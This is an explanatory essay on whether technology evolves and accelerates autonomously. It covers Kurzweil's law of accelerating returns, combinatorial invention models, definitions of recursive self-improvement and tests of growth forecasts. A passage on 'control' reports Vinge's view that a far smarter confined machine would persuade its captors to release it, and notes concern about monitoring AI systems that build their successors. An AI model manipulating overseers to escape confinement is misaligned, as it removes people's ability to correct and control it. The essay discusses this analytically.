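# Is Technology an Autonomous, Self-Accelerating Process? Accelerating Returns and Recursive Self-Improvement

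## What does it mean to call technology autonomous and self-accelerating?

Some writers treat technology more as a natural process than as a collection of tools. They hold that inventions descend from earlier inventions much as species do, that each round of invention supplies better means for the next, that the process speeds up, and that at some point people stop steering it. This view is closely related to technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. It now matters in practice because a version of it underlies a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that progress will then be too fast for people to follow.

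The idea predates the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in the 1860s about machines evolving as animals do. Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with the mathematician about ever faster technical change, which, in Ulam's paraphrase, seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" for what would follow once machines could design better machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, centred the idea on greater-than-human intelligence, whereas von Neumann, he remarked, still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended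 the idea into a general law for biology and technology. AI laboratories have since adopted the vocabulary. OpenAI wrote about the dangers of "recursive self-improvement" in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives internal figures on how much development work the company now delegates to its own models.

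### Chips that help to design chips

Kurzweil's essay makes four claims without separating them: technology evolves, its products help to make their successors, this help speeds up progress, and the process will "literally get out of our control". Each step from one claim to the next needs its own premise, though a reader who accepts the first claim can easily feel committed to the last. The history of the microprocessor illustrates these gaps.

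Processors descend from earlier processors. Intel's first, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes how the 80386 team started with modules from the 80286, some of which reached the finished chip almost unchanged. This is evolution in the loose sense of descent with modification, which does not require products to take part in the designing. Violins have evolved this way without helping to design their successors. Computers played only a small part in designing early processors. In the 1970s they checked Intel's layouts and simulated small circuits, but engineers did most of the design work with pencil and paper. Intel wrote a logic simulator and tried it on the 8086, but the attempt failed because the program's generic components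 did not match the engineers' tricky circuits.

Computers gradually took on more of the work of designing chips. The Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs* describes how, by 1966, James Koford and his colleagues at IBM were capturing circuit designs on graphical displays, checking them for errors and converting them automatically into the patterns used in manufacture. For the 80386, Intel's engineers ran a program on an IBM mainframe that rearranged standard circuit cells until it found a good layout. Google now uses AI to help design the chips that AI runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly optimises its next generation of AI chips with AlphaEvolve, an agent that designs algorithms, and that one circuit the agent proposed went into the silicon. People have stayed involved throughout. Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils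 AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* noted that another Google system, which lays out parts of chips, handled a limited set of blocks while human developers did most of the work.

Chip design is therefore a feedback loop, which means that the system's output is later used as its input. But the loop did not make transistor counts grow faster. By Intel's dates, the count doubled about every 1.9 years between the 4004 of 1971 and the 80286 of 1982. It doubled about every 2.4 years between 1982 and 1993, when automated design came into serious use. This is weak evidence, because it covers only a few chips from one company and the rates depend on which chips are compared, but there is no sign of faster growth.

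The tools kept chip design from slowing progress. Gordon Moore, whose 1965 forecast of steady growth in transistor counts became known as Moore's law, had worried that engineers might not be able to design such complicated products quickly enough. Gelsinger and his co-authors credit new software at every processor generation with solving this problem, since Intel could not hire an exponentially growing number of designers. Research effort in the wider field still grew. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The two accounts are compatible because the first concerns design teams at a single firm and the second covers all the research behind denser chips.

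Acceleration would not by itself put technology beyond human control, either. Kurzweil tracks computing speed per dollar instead of transistor counts, and on his figures it doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. Midway through that period Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, decided that the company needed a new processor every two years. He concluded that only new tools could keep that pace, and offered to support the university research that would supply them. Even if Kurzweil is right, then, the acceleration depended partly on what Yu chose to fund. But competition limited Yu's choices. Other manufacturers of the 80286 were finding ways to make their versions faster, which caused what Gelsinger and colleagues call a minor crisis inside Intel.

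### Three senses of "autonomous"

Pressure like that is one reason people call technology autonomous. The word can mean that technology is undirected, in that nobody chooses its overall course even though many people choose their own part of it. It can also mean that technology is unstoppable, in that nobody could halt it even if they wanted to. Or it can mean that technology is self-running, with no human labour involved.

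A technology can be undirected, self-running or hard to stop without being all three. The chip industry of the 1980s was undirected, since Yu set a schedule only for Intel and nobody set one for the whole industry, but it depended on human labour. A government can ban or tax something that nobody planned, so an undirected technology may still be stoppable. A fully automatic factory runs itself, but its owner can stop it by cutting the power. An arms race may employ thousands of engineers and still be very hard for any of the rivals to leave.

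Vinge argued that technology is autonomous in the sense that it cannot be stopped. If superhuman intelligence is possible, he wrote, it will come, even if every government in the world understands the threat and fears it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument would apply equally to a technology that advanced slowly. It assumes that rivals cannot reach a lasting agreement and that bans fail whenever the prize is large enough. Vinge's example of a prohibition comes from a novel, and he offered no historical cases to support either assumption.

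Vinge also hedged more than his reputation suggests. He wrote that people are "the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions. He allowed that the singularity might never happen. In that case, he thought, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the work of designing more complex chips. Moore had raised the same worry earlier.

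"Control" needs the same care, because writers who predict its loss mean different things by it. Kurzweil expects progress to become too fast for people to follow, at least until they merge with their machines. Vinge worries that a machine much cleverer than people would not remain their tool, and that confining it would fail because one that thinks a million times faster than its captors would eventually persuade them to release it. Anthropic is concerned more specifically that people's ability to secure AI systems, monitor them and shape their behaviour will matter much more once those systems fully build their own successors. All of these problems could arise in a society that chose its technologies deliberately, and a society could also lose its say over which machines get built even if every machine did exactly what its owner told it.

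### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Speeding up" is just as ambiguous. Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so the steps get bigger but the percentage growth rate stays constant. Under double-exponential growth, that rate grows exponentially. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the size already reached, so strongly that the formula gives infinity at a finite date.

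In the table, all three kinds of growth start at 1 and grow at first by 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously. If t is the number of years, exponential growth is exp(t/10), and its rate stays constant. Double-exponential growth is exp(exp(t/10) − 1), and its rate also rises by 10 per cent a year. Hyperbolic growth is 1/(1 − t/10), and its rate is proportional to the level, so the rate doubles when the level doubles.

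| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | none |
| 30 | 20.1 | 194 million | none |

At year 5 the two faster curves differ by less than 5 per cent, so they would be hard to tell apart using patchy historical data. By year 10 one has reached infinity and the other is still below 6. No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula that fits the past has to fail before the date when it predicts infinity. Economists call the two cases "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions, terms included in Cunningham's (2026) survey of the field's vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In Type I the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, while in Type II output becomes infinite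 in finite time. Kurzweil claims double-exponential growth and says that the growth rates remain finite. His Singularity is a stretch of the curve that looks vertical to people with today's brains, although the curve has no mathematical break there.

A growth curve alone does not show whether output is growing because it feeds on itself or because people put more and more work into it. To call acceleration self-sustaining is to claim that the growth rate rises with the level already reached while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states a test for this using a standard economic model of innovation. Suppose the level of technology rises by 1 per cent and the research workforce does not change. If the yearly improvement, measured in absolute terms, rises by less than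 1 per cent, the growth rate falls towards zero as technology advances. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth stays exponential. If it rises by more than 1 per cent, acceleration is self-sustaining for as long as the figure stays above 1 per cent.

Steady exponential growth in technology may depend on a growing research workforce. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in technology increases the amount of improvement per year by half of 1 per cent, and that technology starts at 1 with a growth rate of 10 per cent, as in the table. With a fixed workforce, it reaches only 6.25 after thirty years, against 20.1 in the exponential column, and its growth rate falls to 4 per cent. If the workforce instead grows by 5 per cent a year, and twice the researchers produce twice the improvement, the growth rate stays at 10 per cent indefinitely and technology follows the exponential column exactly. Over the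 thirty years, the workforce grows to about four and a half times its original size, which somebody looking only at the output would not see. Technology's growth would start to slow as soon as the workforce stopped growing.

Semiconductors look like this second case. The doublings continued, but the number of researchers behind each one grew 18-fold. Drawing on earlier estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues put the response well below 1 per cent, the level needed for even steady growth without extra researchers. The same caution applies to a curve that bends upwards, because inputs that grow at a rising rate can also cause that bend.

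### Recursive self-improvement and its rival meanings

When the loop runs through AI, it is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Broadly, the term means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. This definition doesn't specify whether people still do part of the work or whether progress accelerates, but many authors use definitions that specify one or the other. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted some of the competing uses in a note on the economics paper, which two of its staff co-wrote. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous development.

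The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can change within weeks at a single company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw early signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic used the same term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and stated that nobody had built one yet and that it was not inevitable. Cunningham records that Clark then distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity gains compound. Headlines that disagree about whether RSI has begun may well describe the same facts.

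The meaning of "self" in "self-improvement" is also open to dispute. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* contrasts an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI, with a "hard" kind, in which a system rebuilds itself to be more efficient while keeping the same memories and goals. The laboratories' forecasts mostly concern the easy kind, in which improvement happens across a succession of models, as with the processors, and no single machine has to rewrite itself.

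Cunningham and colleagues abandon RSI as a technical term. They point out that its loosest meaning, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Koford's 1966 circuit designs would qualify. Their table of definitions has four terms instead. Two of these, feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration, are defined above. "R&D automatability" is the point at which AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. They define an "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

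One of these terms can apply without the next. A firm might keep employing people even if AI could do all its research, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration either. New ideas might become harder to find, or computing power for experiments might run short, so machines that design better machines need not cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Acceleration also does not require full automation. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration keeps human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero, so AI progress could in principle accelerate while the same few hundred people kept working on it.

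The economists' definition of an intelligence explosion is also stricter than the ordinary one. Most people who use the phrase mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. If AI capabilities followed the table's double-exponential column, they would eventually meet the ordinary definition but never the economists'.

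## Does technology evolve as living things do?

Kurzweil's law starts from the premise that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. Intel's processors showed descent with modification, but evolution by natural selection requires more than that. The geneticist Richard Lewontin summarised the conditions in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, if offspring inherit some of that variation, and if some variants survive or reproduce better because of it. Such selection is an optimisation process, since it reliably moves a population towards whatever survives without anyone intending it. Lewontin's conditions don't require genes, so designs could in principle meet them.

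Variation among technologies is easy to find, for example in rival manufacturers' versions of the 80286. Inheritance is indirect, because engineers have to copy part of an old design into a new one, as Intel's did for the 80386. Designs therefore have descendants only if people reuse them. Designs also differ in how well they survive. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) treat the decline of carriages, harness shops and buggies after the invention of the car as extinction.

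Technology can therefore evolve by selection, but Lewontin's conditions entail neither acceleration nor a loss of human control. Some living lineages have changed little in a hundred million years, and breeders have steered the evolution of dogs and wheat for millennia. Anyone who argues that evolution speeds up technology needs a further mechanism. The one usually proposed is that inventors build new things out of old ones.

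### Invention by combination

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that every new device combines existing components, which are themselves devices made of components, and may later become a component of other devices. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) gives the example of radio. In 1912 engineers combined an existing vacuum tube, the triode, with other parts to make an amplifier circuit. With amplifiers they could make oscillators, which generate pure waves, and then mixers, which shift the frequency of a signal. These parts went into radio transmitters and receivers, which made broadcasting possible.

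New parts also come from outside technology, when people discover a natural phenomenon and find a way to use it. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) calls both processes "not at all Darwinian". Darwin's theory mostly concerns small changes that accumulate within a lineage, whereas radio combined parts with separate histories.

*An -ology of technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, asked whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and what Arthur's theory could predict. Arthur's best answer is an experiment he and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak published in the journal *Complexity* in 2006. Arthur points out in *An Experiment in Evolution* that a computer would struggle to judge whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, which makes ammonia, would do anything useful. He and Polak therefore restricted their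 artificial world to logic circuits, because a program can check exactly what a circuit does.

Most runs began with a single part, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step the program randomly wired together two to twelve existing components and compared the result with a list of needs. These ranged from negation, which turns a 1 into a 0, to the addition of two 8-bit numbers. The program kept a new circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit or did the same job with fewer parts. Every circuit it kept became a component that later steps could use.

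Within 250,000 steps the program had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers, test whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, and combine eight inputs at once, although no single run produced all of them. Inventions came in clusters. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR, which outputs 1 if either input is 1, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. A better circuit could also make several older ones useless, along with any parts used only in them. Arthur and Polak compare these collapses to the "gales of destruction" that the economist Joseph Schumpeter saw in capitalism.

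In their most informative runs, Arthur and Polak changed the list of needs. When they cut it to goals that seemed useful for building adders, the program produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the broader list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder. Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit, from the short list. Without this intermediate goal, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Random search could not make up for the missing goal because there are too many possibilities. An 8-bit adder is one of more than 10^177,554 functions with the same number of inputs and outputs.

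This is good evidence that complicated devices need useful stepping stones. The biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues had found the same for complex features in a simulation of biological evolution. Arthur and Polak's experiment is much weaker evidence that technology directs itself, because they wrote the list of needs, and changing the list altered what the program invented and how quickly. They also chose needs that build on one another in regular patterns. When they set randomly generated functions as goals instead, the program often failed to reach them. In a note they defend the claim that technology creates itself, but only if "we bracket the human activities that create new technologies", and those activities are what is in dispute.

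### The adjacent possible

The simulation did not test whether combination makes invention accelerate without limit. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors have argued that it does. Kauffman calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned this idea into an equation, which others have since modified. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, where TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, write it as follows:

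M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ α(i) × C(M(t), i), summed over i from 2 to M(t)

Here M(t) is the number of different items at step t, and μ is the fraction of them that disappear at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and α(i) is the share of those combinations that yield something new. The 2018 version also let inventors modify a single item, and it had no separate term for items that disappear.

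The arithmetic is easiest if nothing disappears and α is the same for combinations of every size. M items allow 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more. Two items therefore allow one combination, three allow four (three pairs and the full set), and ten allow 1,013. If every combination produces a new item, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38.

That sequence has no flat stretch, but one appears when success is rare. Suppose one combination in a hundred works at each step, so that α is 0.01. With two items there is one combination, so the first step adds 0.01 of an item and brings the total to 2.01. (The fractions make sense as averages over many histories.) The second step adds slightly more and brings it to 2.02. Continuing in the same way gives this table:

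| Step | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.24 |
| 40 | 2.62 |
| 60 | 3.37 |
| 80 | 8.05 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26.1 |
| 83 | more than 700,000 |

The third item takes 53 steps to arrive, the fourth takes 16 more and the fifth only six more. At step 84 the total has more than 200,000 digits. Cortês and her co-authors explain that each new item at least doubles the options, because it can replace an existing item in anything that was possible before. The total stays finite only because the equation uses separate time steps. If time ran continuously, the total would reach infinity in a finite time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also derives this result.

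Pairs are enough to produce the explosion, even without larger combinations. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of items that already exist, which is hyperbolic growth. Koppl and colleagues in practice allow at most four items per combination, and their curve still shows explosive growth.

The decisive assumption is that a constant share of all possible combinations succeeds, however many there are. This makes sense only if inventors can try all of them, or a constant share, at every step. With 30 items there are already more than a billion combinations. If a fixed group of inventors can instead test only 100 combinations per step, and one in a hundred works, they add one item per step. The total then grows linearly, and its percentage growth rate falls. The equation has no term for inventors,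 so it assumes self-sustaining acceleration from the start. Cortês and colleagues recognise that a limited number of inventors might moderate the explosion, but leave that version for future work.

US patent records support Arthur's basic claim. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) examines patents from 1790 to 2010, using the codes with which the Patent Office labels the technologies that make each invention novel. Seventy-seven per cent of the patents carry at least two codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, so inventors were mostly recombining technologies that the Office already recognised.

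But the number of new combinations rose in proportion to the number of patents and did not keep up with the number of possible combinations. For almost two hundred years, every ten additional patents produced roughly six new combinations. The roughly 161,000 patent codes allow about 13 billion pairs alone, so there was no shortage of options. Patent codes are an imperfect measure because they leave out unpatented inventions and depend on how examiners draw categories, but only a very large distortion could hide growth like that in the table.

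Swedish data support the same conclusion. In *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, Taalbi (2022) examined new products in Sweden's engineering industry between 1908 and 2016 and found that the rate of innovation rises in proportion to the number of past innovations, which produces exponential growth but no explosion. Taalbi adds that if the TAP equation described individual firms, the firm with the most innovations would eventually dominate innovation, but the Swedish data show no such pattern. He suggests that firms are limited in how much they can search. In biomedicine, *Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations* (2022) cites earlier findings that output grows exponentially while innovation grows only linearly.

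The evidence for the equation is mostly the shape of long historical curves. Koppl and colleagues fitted their model to world economic output from AD 1 to 2015 and concluded that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause. They argue that people had tinkered in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that a takeoff was bound to come eventually. This would make technology autonomous in a strong sense, because laws and institutions could change when the takeoff happened but not whether it did. But Koppl and colleagues chose the parameters to give a reasonable fit and took population from historical estimates, so part of the rise in output comes from outside the equation.

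The inevitability of the explosion also depends on assuming that the stock of goods never shrinks. Steel and colleagues simulated a version that starts with ten items. With no losses, the explosion takes an average of about 242 steps, according to their formula. When they let about 1 per cent of items disappear at each step, the number of items exploded in seven of ten runs and fell to zero in the other three. They say only that the model fits the history of human tools "at least qualitatively". They concede that the curve might instead reflect a rise in the rate of invention caused by changes such as mass production, international travel and transport, and computing.

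*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work To Construct Their Expanding Phase Space?* (2022) goes much further, proposing that the equation roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules over 13.8 billion years and of species over 4 billion, as well as that of tools. But a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is a common shape that many mechanisms can produce. The equation is also flexible. In one variant that Cortês and her colleagues studied, growth is almost exactly exponential until the explosion begins, with essentially no warning, so no amount of steady growth could refute that variant.

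### Butler's clover and Kelly's technium

All these models leave out the people who do the combining. Samuel Butler saw that this was the weak point of the analogy, and he had an ingenious reply. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he traced the ancestry of machines back to the lever, the wedge, the screw and the pulley, and predicted, with some irony, that people would become the machines' caretakers and attend to their reproduction.

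Butler returned to the subject in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a scholar from an imaginary country writes a treatise against machines. The scholar answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. The bee is part of that system, and people may likewise be part of the machines'. He adds that a machine need not come from a machine of the same kind, since a butterfly lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar. But he admits that machines so far have only "the germ of a true reproductive system".

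The clover example shows that a thing can evolve while depending completely on another species, but not that the other species has lost control. Bees don't decide which kinds of clover should exist, whereas people argue about which machines to build and sometimes decide against one. Another Erewhonian writer in Butler's novel offers a rival view, treating machines as extra limbs, which would make their evolution part of human evolution.

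Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the idea its best-known modern form. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he uses "technium" for the whole interconnected system of technology, including culture, law and software, and describes it as something like a new kingdom of life. By the technium's "wants" he means tendencies, not conscious desires. He argues that the technium continues trends that began in biology, such as growing complexity and diversity, and that simultaneous inventions show how little technological progress depends on any one inventor.

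The complexity trend is hard to test, as Kelly explains on his blog, The Technium. A crystal is simple because it repeats one pattern, and a lump of granite is more complex because it is less predictable. By the same logic, a string of random numbers would be the most complex thing of all. Without an agreed measure that ranks a jet engine above random noise, nobody can say whether life and technology are becoming more complex in the same sense. Even if they are, a shared trend doesn't show that the technium has a direction of its own, because people might just keep choosing more capable devices.

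### Foresight, borrowing and dependence

Critics of the analogy point out that mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, while engineers know what they are trying to make and don't design a bridge by changing an old one at random. Arthur and Polak accept that people today rarely invent by combining parts at random.

Students of cultural evolution, who adapt biologists' population models to skills and ideas, reply that selection doesn't require blind variation. In the 1980s Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled what they call "guided variation", in which people improve what they have learned before they pass it on. Selection still affects the outcome in such a model as long as people make mistakes, and designers make many, as Intel did with the logic simulator that failed on the 8086. In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how well people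 need to understand a technology to improve it. Participants adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each passed some results on to the next person in a chain. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve.

That experiment shows that foresight can be unnecessary for designing a simple wheel, but not that it adds little to designing a processor. In general, the better designers can foresee what will work, the more a technology's course reflects what they and their employers want, although the industry as a whole may still be undirected.

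The next difference is that ideas cross lineages freely. The aeroplane combined the glider with the internal combustion engine, whereas dogs, as Cortês and her colleagues point out, do not evolve by merging their genome with that of a plant they have chewed. The usual reply is that living lineages mix too, since bacteria pass genes between species and many plants hybridise. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge compared the history of the cornet with that of fossil animals and found that cornet makers borrowed so much from one another that a simple branching tree could not represent the instrument's history. Lewontin's conditions for evolution do not require a tree, so borrowing does not stop technology from evolving.

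However, it weakens any inference from the pace of biological evolution to the pace of technology. Invention is supposed to accelerate because it can combine parts from separate lineages, which animals mostly cannot do. If that is why technology speeds up, the history of animals is a poor guide to how fast it will develop, and the case for acceleration has to rest on data about technology itself.

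Machines also depend on people to make, buy and use them. Defenders of the analogy can answer as Butler did, or point to viruses, which cannot reproduce outside a living cell but evolve quickly. Dependence therefore doesn't prevent evolution, but it affects who sets the direction. Wheat, for example, relies on farmers to sow it, and they influence how it evolves by choosing which seed to keep.

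## What is the law of accelerating returns, and how well has it held?

According to the law of accelerating returns, each stage of an evolutionary process provides better methods for the next, so the process keeps getting faster. Kurzweil applies the law to the whole history of life and technology, but most of his forecasts rest on one quantity, the amount of computing that $1,000 will buy. This makes the law easier to test than most grand theories of history. His 2001 essay gives a mechanism, a formula and a list of dated forecasts, and several of those dates have passed.

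### Three premises

The mechanism starts with methods developed at one stage helping to produce the next. Kurzweil argues that DNA stored the results of earlier evolutionary experiments, and that the body plans of the Cambrian period gave later animals a settled design on which brains could develop. His more recent example is computers that help to design computers. In a talk on the website Edge, he describes designers who set some high-level parameters and leave computers to work out twelve levels of intermediate design. The history of Intel's processors supports his claim that computers help with design, but not that this help leads to acceleration.

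Kurzweil's next premise is that people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which he thinks makes the growth rate itself increase. One of his examples is venture capital for high technology, which by his count rose from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. Venture investment fell sharply in the dot-com crash soon afterwards, so this feedback can also run in reverse.

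The last premise is that progress continues because a new approach takes over when an old one is exhausted. Each approach, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Kurzweil points out in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios by then.

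The long-range forecasts depend most on this premise, which has the weakest support of the three. A technology nearing its limits creates demand for a successor, but a successor may not exist. Airliners still fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s, despite demand for faster travel. Kurzweil answers that evolutionary processes have "relatively unbounded" resources, because each stage adds new tools while human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying options. He accepts that matter and energy limit computing, but puts that limit more than a century away.

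Kurzweil concludes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and that progress in the twenty-first century will therefore equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Nobody knows how to measure a year of progress in this sense, so the argument depends on the computing data.

### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two main variables. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed because faster computers are better tools for designing computers:

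V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

Together these give dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W, so knowledge and speed both grow at a constant percentage rate. This is ordinary exponential growth, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

His data had bent upwards, however, so he added a third variable, N, for total spending on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N × V, so dW/dt = C1 × C2 × N × W. The percentage growth rate is C1 × C2 × N, which grows exponentially because N does, and this produces double-exponential growth. If the growth rate starts at 10 per cent, the model reproduces the double-exponential column of the table in the first section when spending rises by 10 per cent a year, and the exponential column when spending is fixed.

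(Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It has t squared in the exponent, which describes a growth rate that rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. But his equations do yield a double exponential, and so does the formula he fitted to the data.)

In this model, therefore, computers that help to design computers produce steady growth. The growth rate rises only because people keep spending more, which the model treats as an outside input, so the acceleration fails the test for being self-sustaining. Kurzweil could reply that spending is part of the process because success attracts it, but the model leaves out that link. If the model included it, and spending rose in proportion to computing speed, growth would be hyperbolic, which Kurzweil does not claim.

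Even the steady growth depends on a generous assumption about how much existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply a much weaker effect.

The spending assumption also conflicts with Kurzweil's own figures. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so a fall in doubling time from three years to one implies that spending tripled. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, notes that the computer industry was a handful of projects in the 1940s and that its revenue had since passed $1 trillion. If spending had risen only a thousandfold, the doubling time in the model would have fallen from three years to about a day. Extra spending must have brought steeply diminishing returns, which fits the rising research effort behind each doubling of chip density.

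### The forecasts against the record

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 well-known calculators and computers. They cover five paradigms: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, so he thought the trend could continue after Moore's law ended.

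Other data support Kurzweil's account of the past. *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. It rejected steady exponential growth in all six, but could not reject growth with shrinking doubling times.

Kurzweil fitted the following formula to his own points:

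Calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of this curve.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 0.7 |

To derive dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each making 200 calculations a second. He forecast that supercomputers would match this capacity by 2010, that $1,000 would buy it around 2023, and that $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains by about 2049. From 2000 onwards he counts the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he takes to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary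 ones, so his forecasts do not measure quite the same thing as his historical data.

Supercomputers reached the forecast speed nearly on time. In late 2010 the leader of the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines, ran at about an eighth of the required speed, and a later leader exceeded it in 2013. The forecast for $1,000 machines was less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022 at $1,599, performs at most about 1.3 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, according to Nvidia. That is about 1/24 of the performance per dollar that Kurzweil forecast, or 1/14 after adjusting for inflation since 2001, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

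A miss of that size matters because the doubling time has grown. If it were still shrinking, Kurzweil's curve would make up the difference in about four years. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or every two years for the models that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of about one year for the same period.

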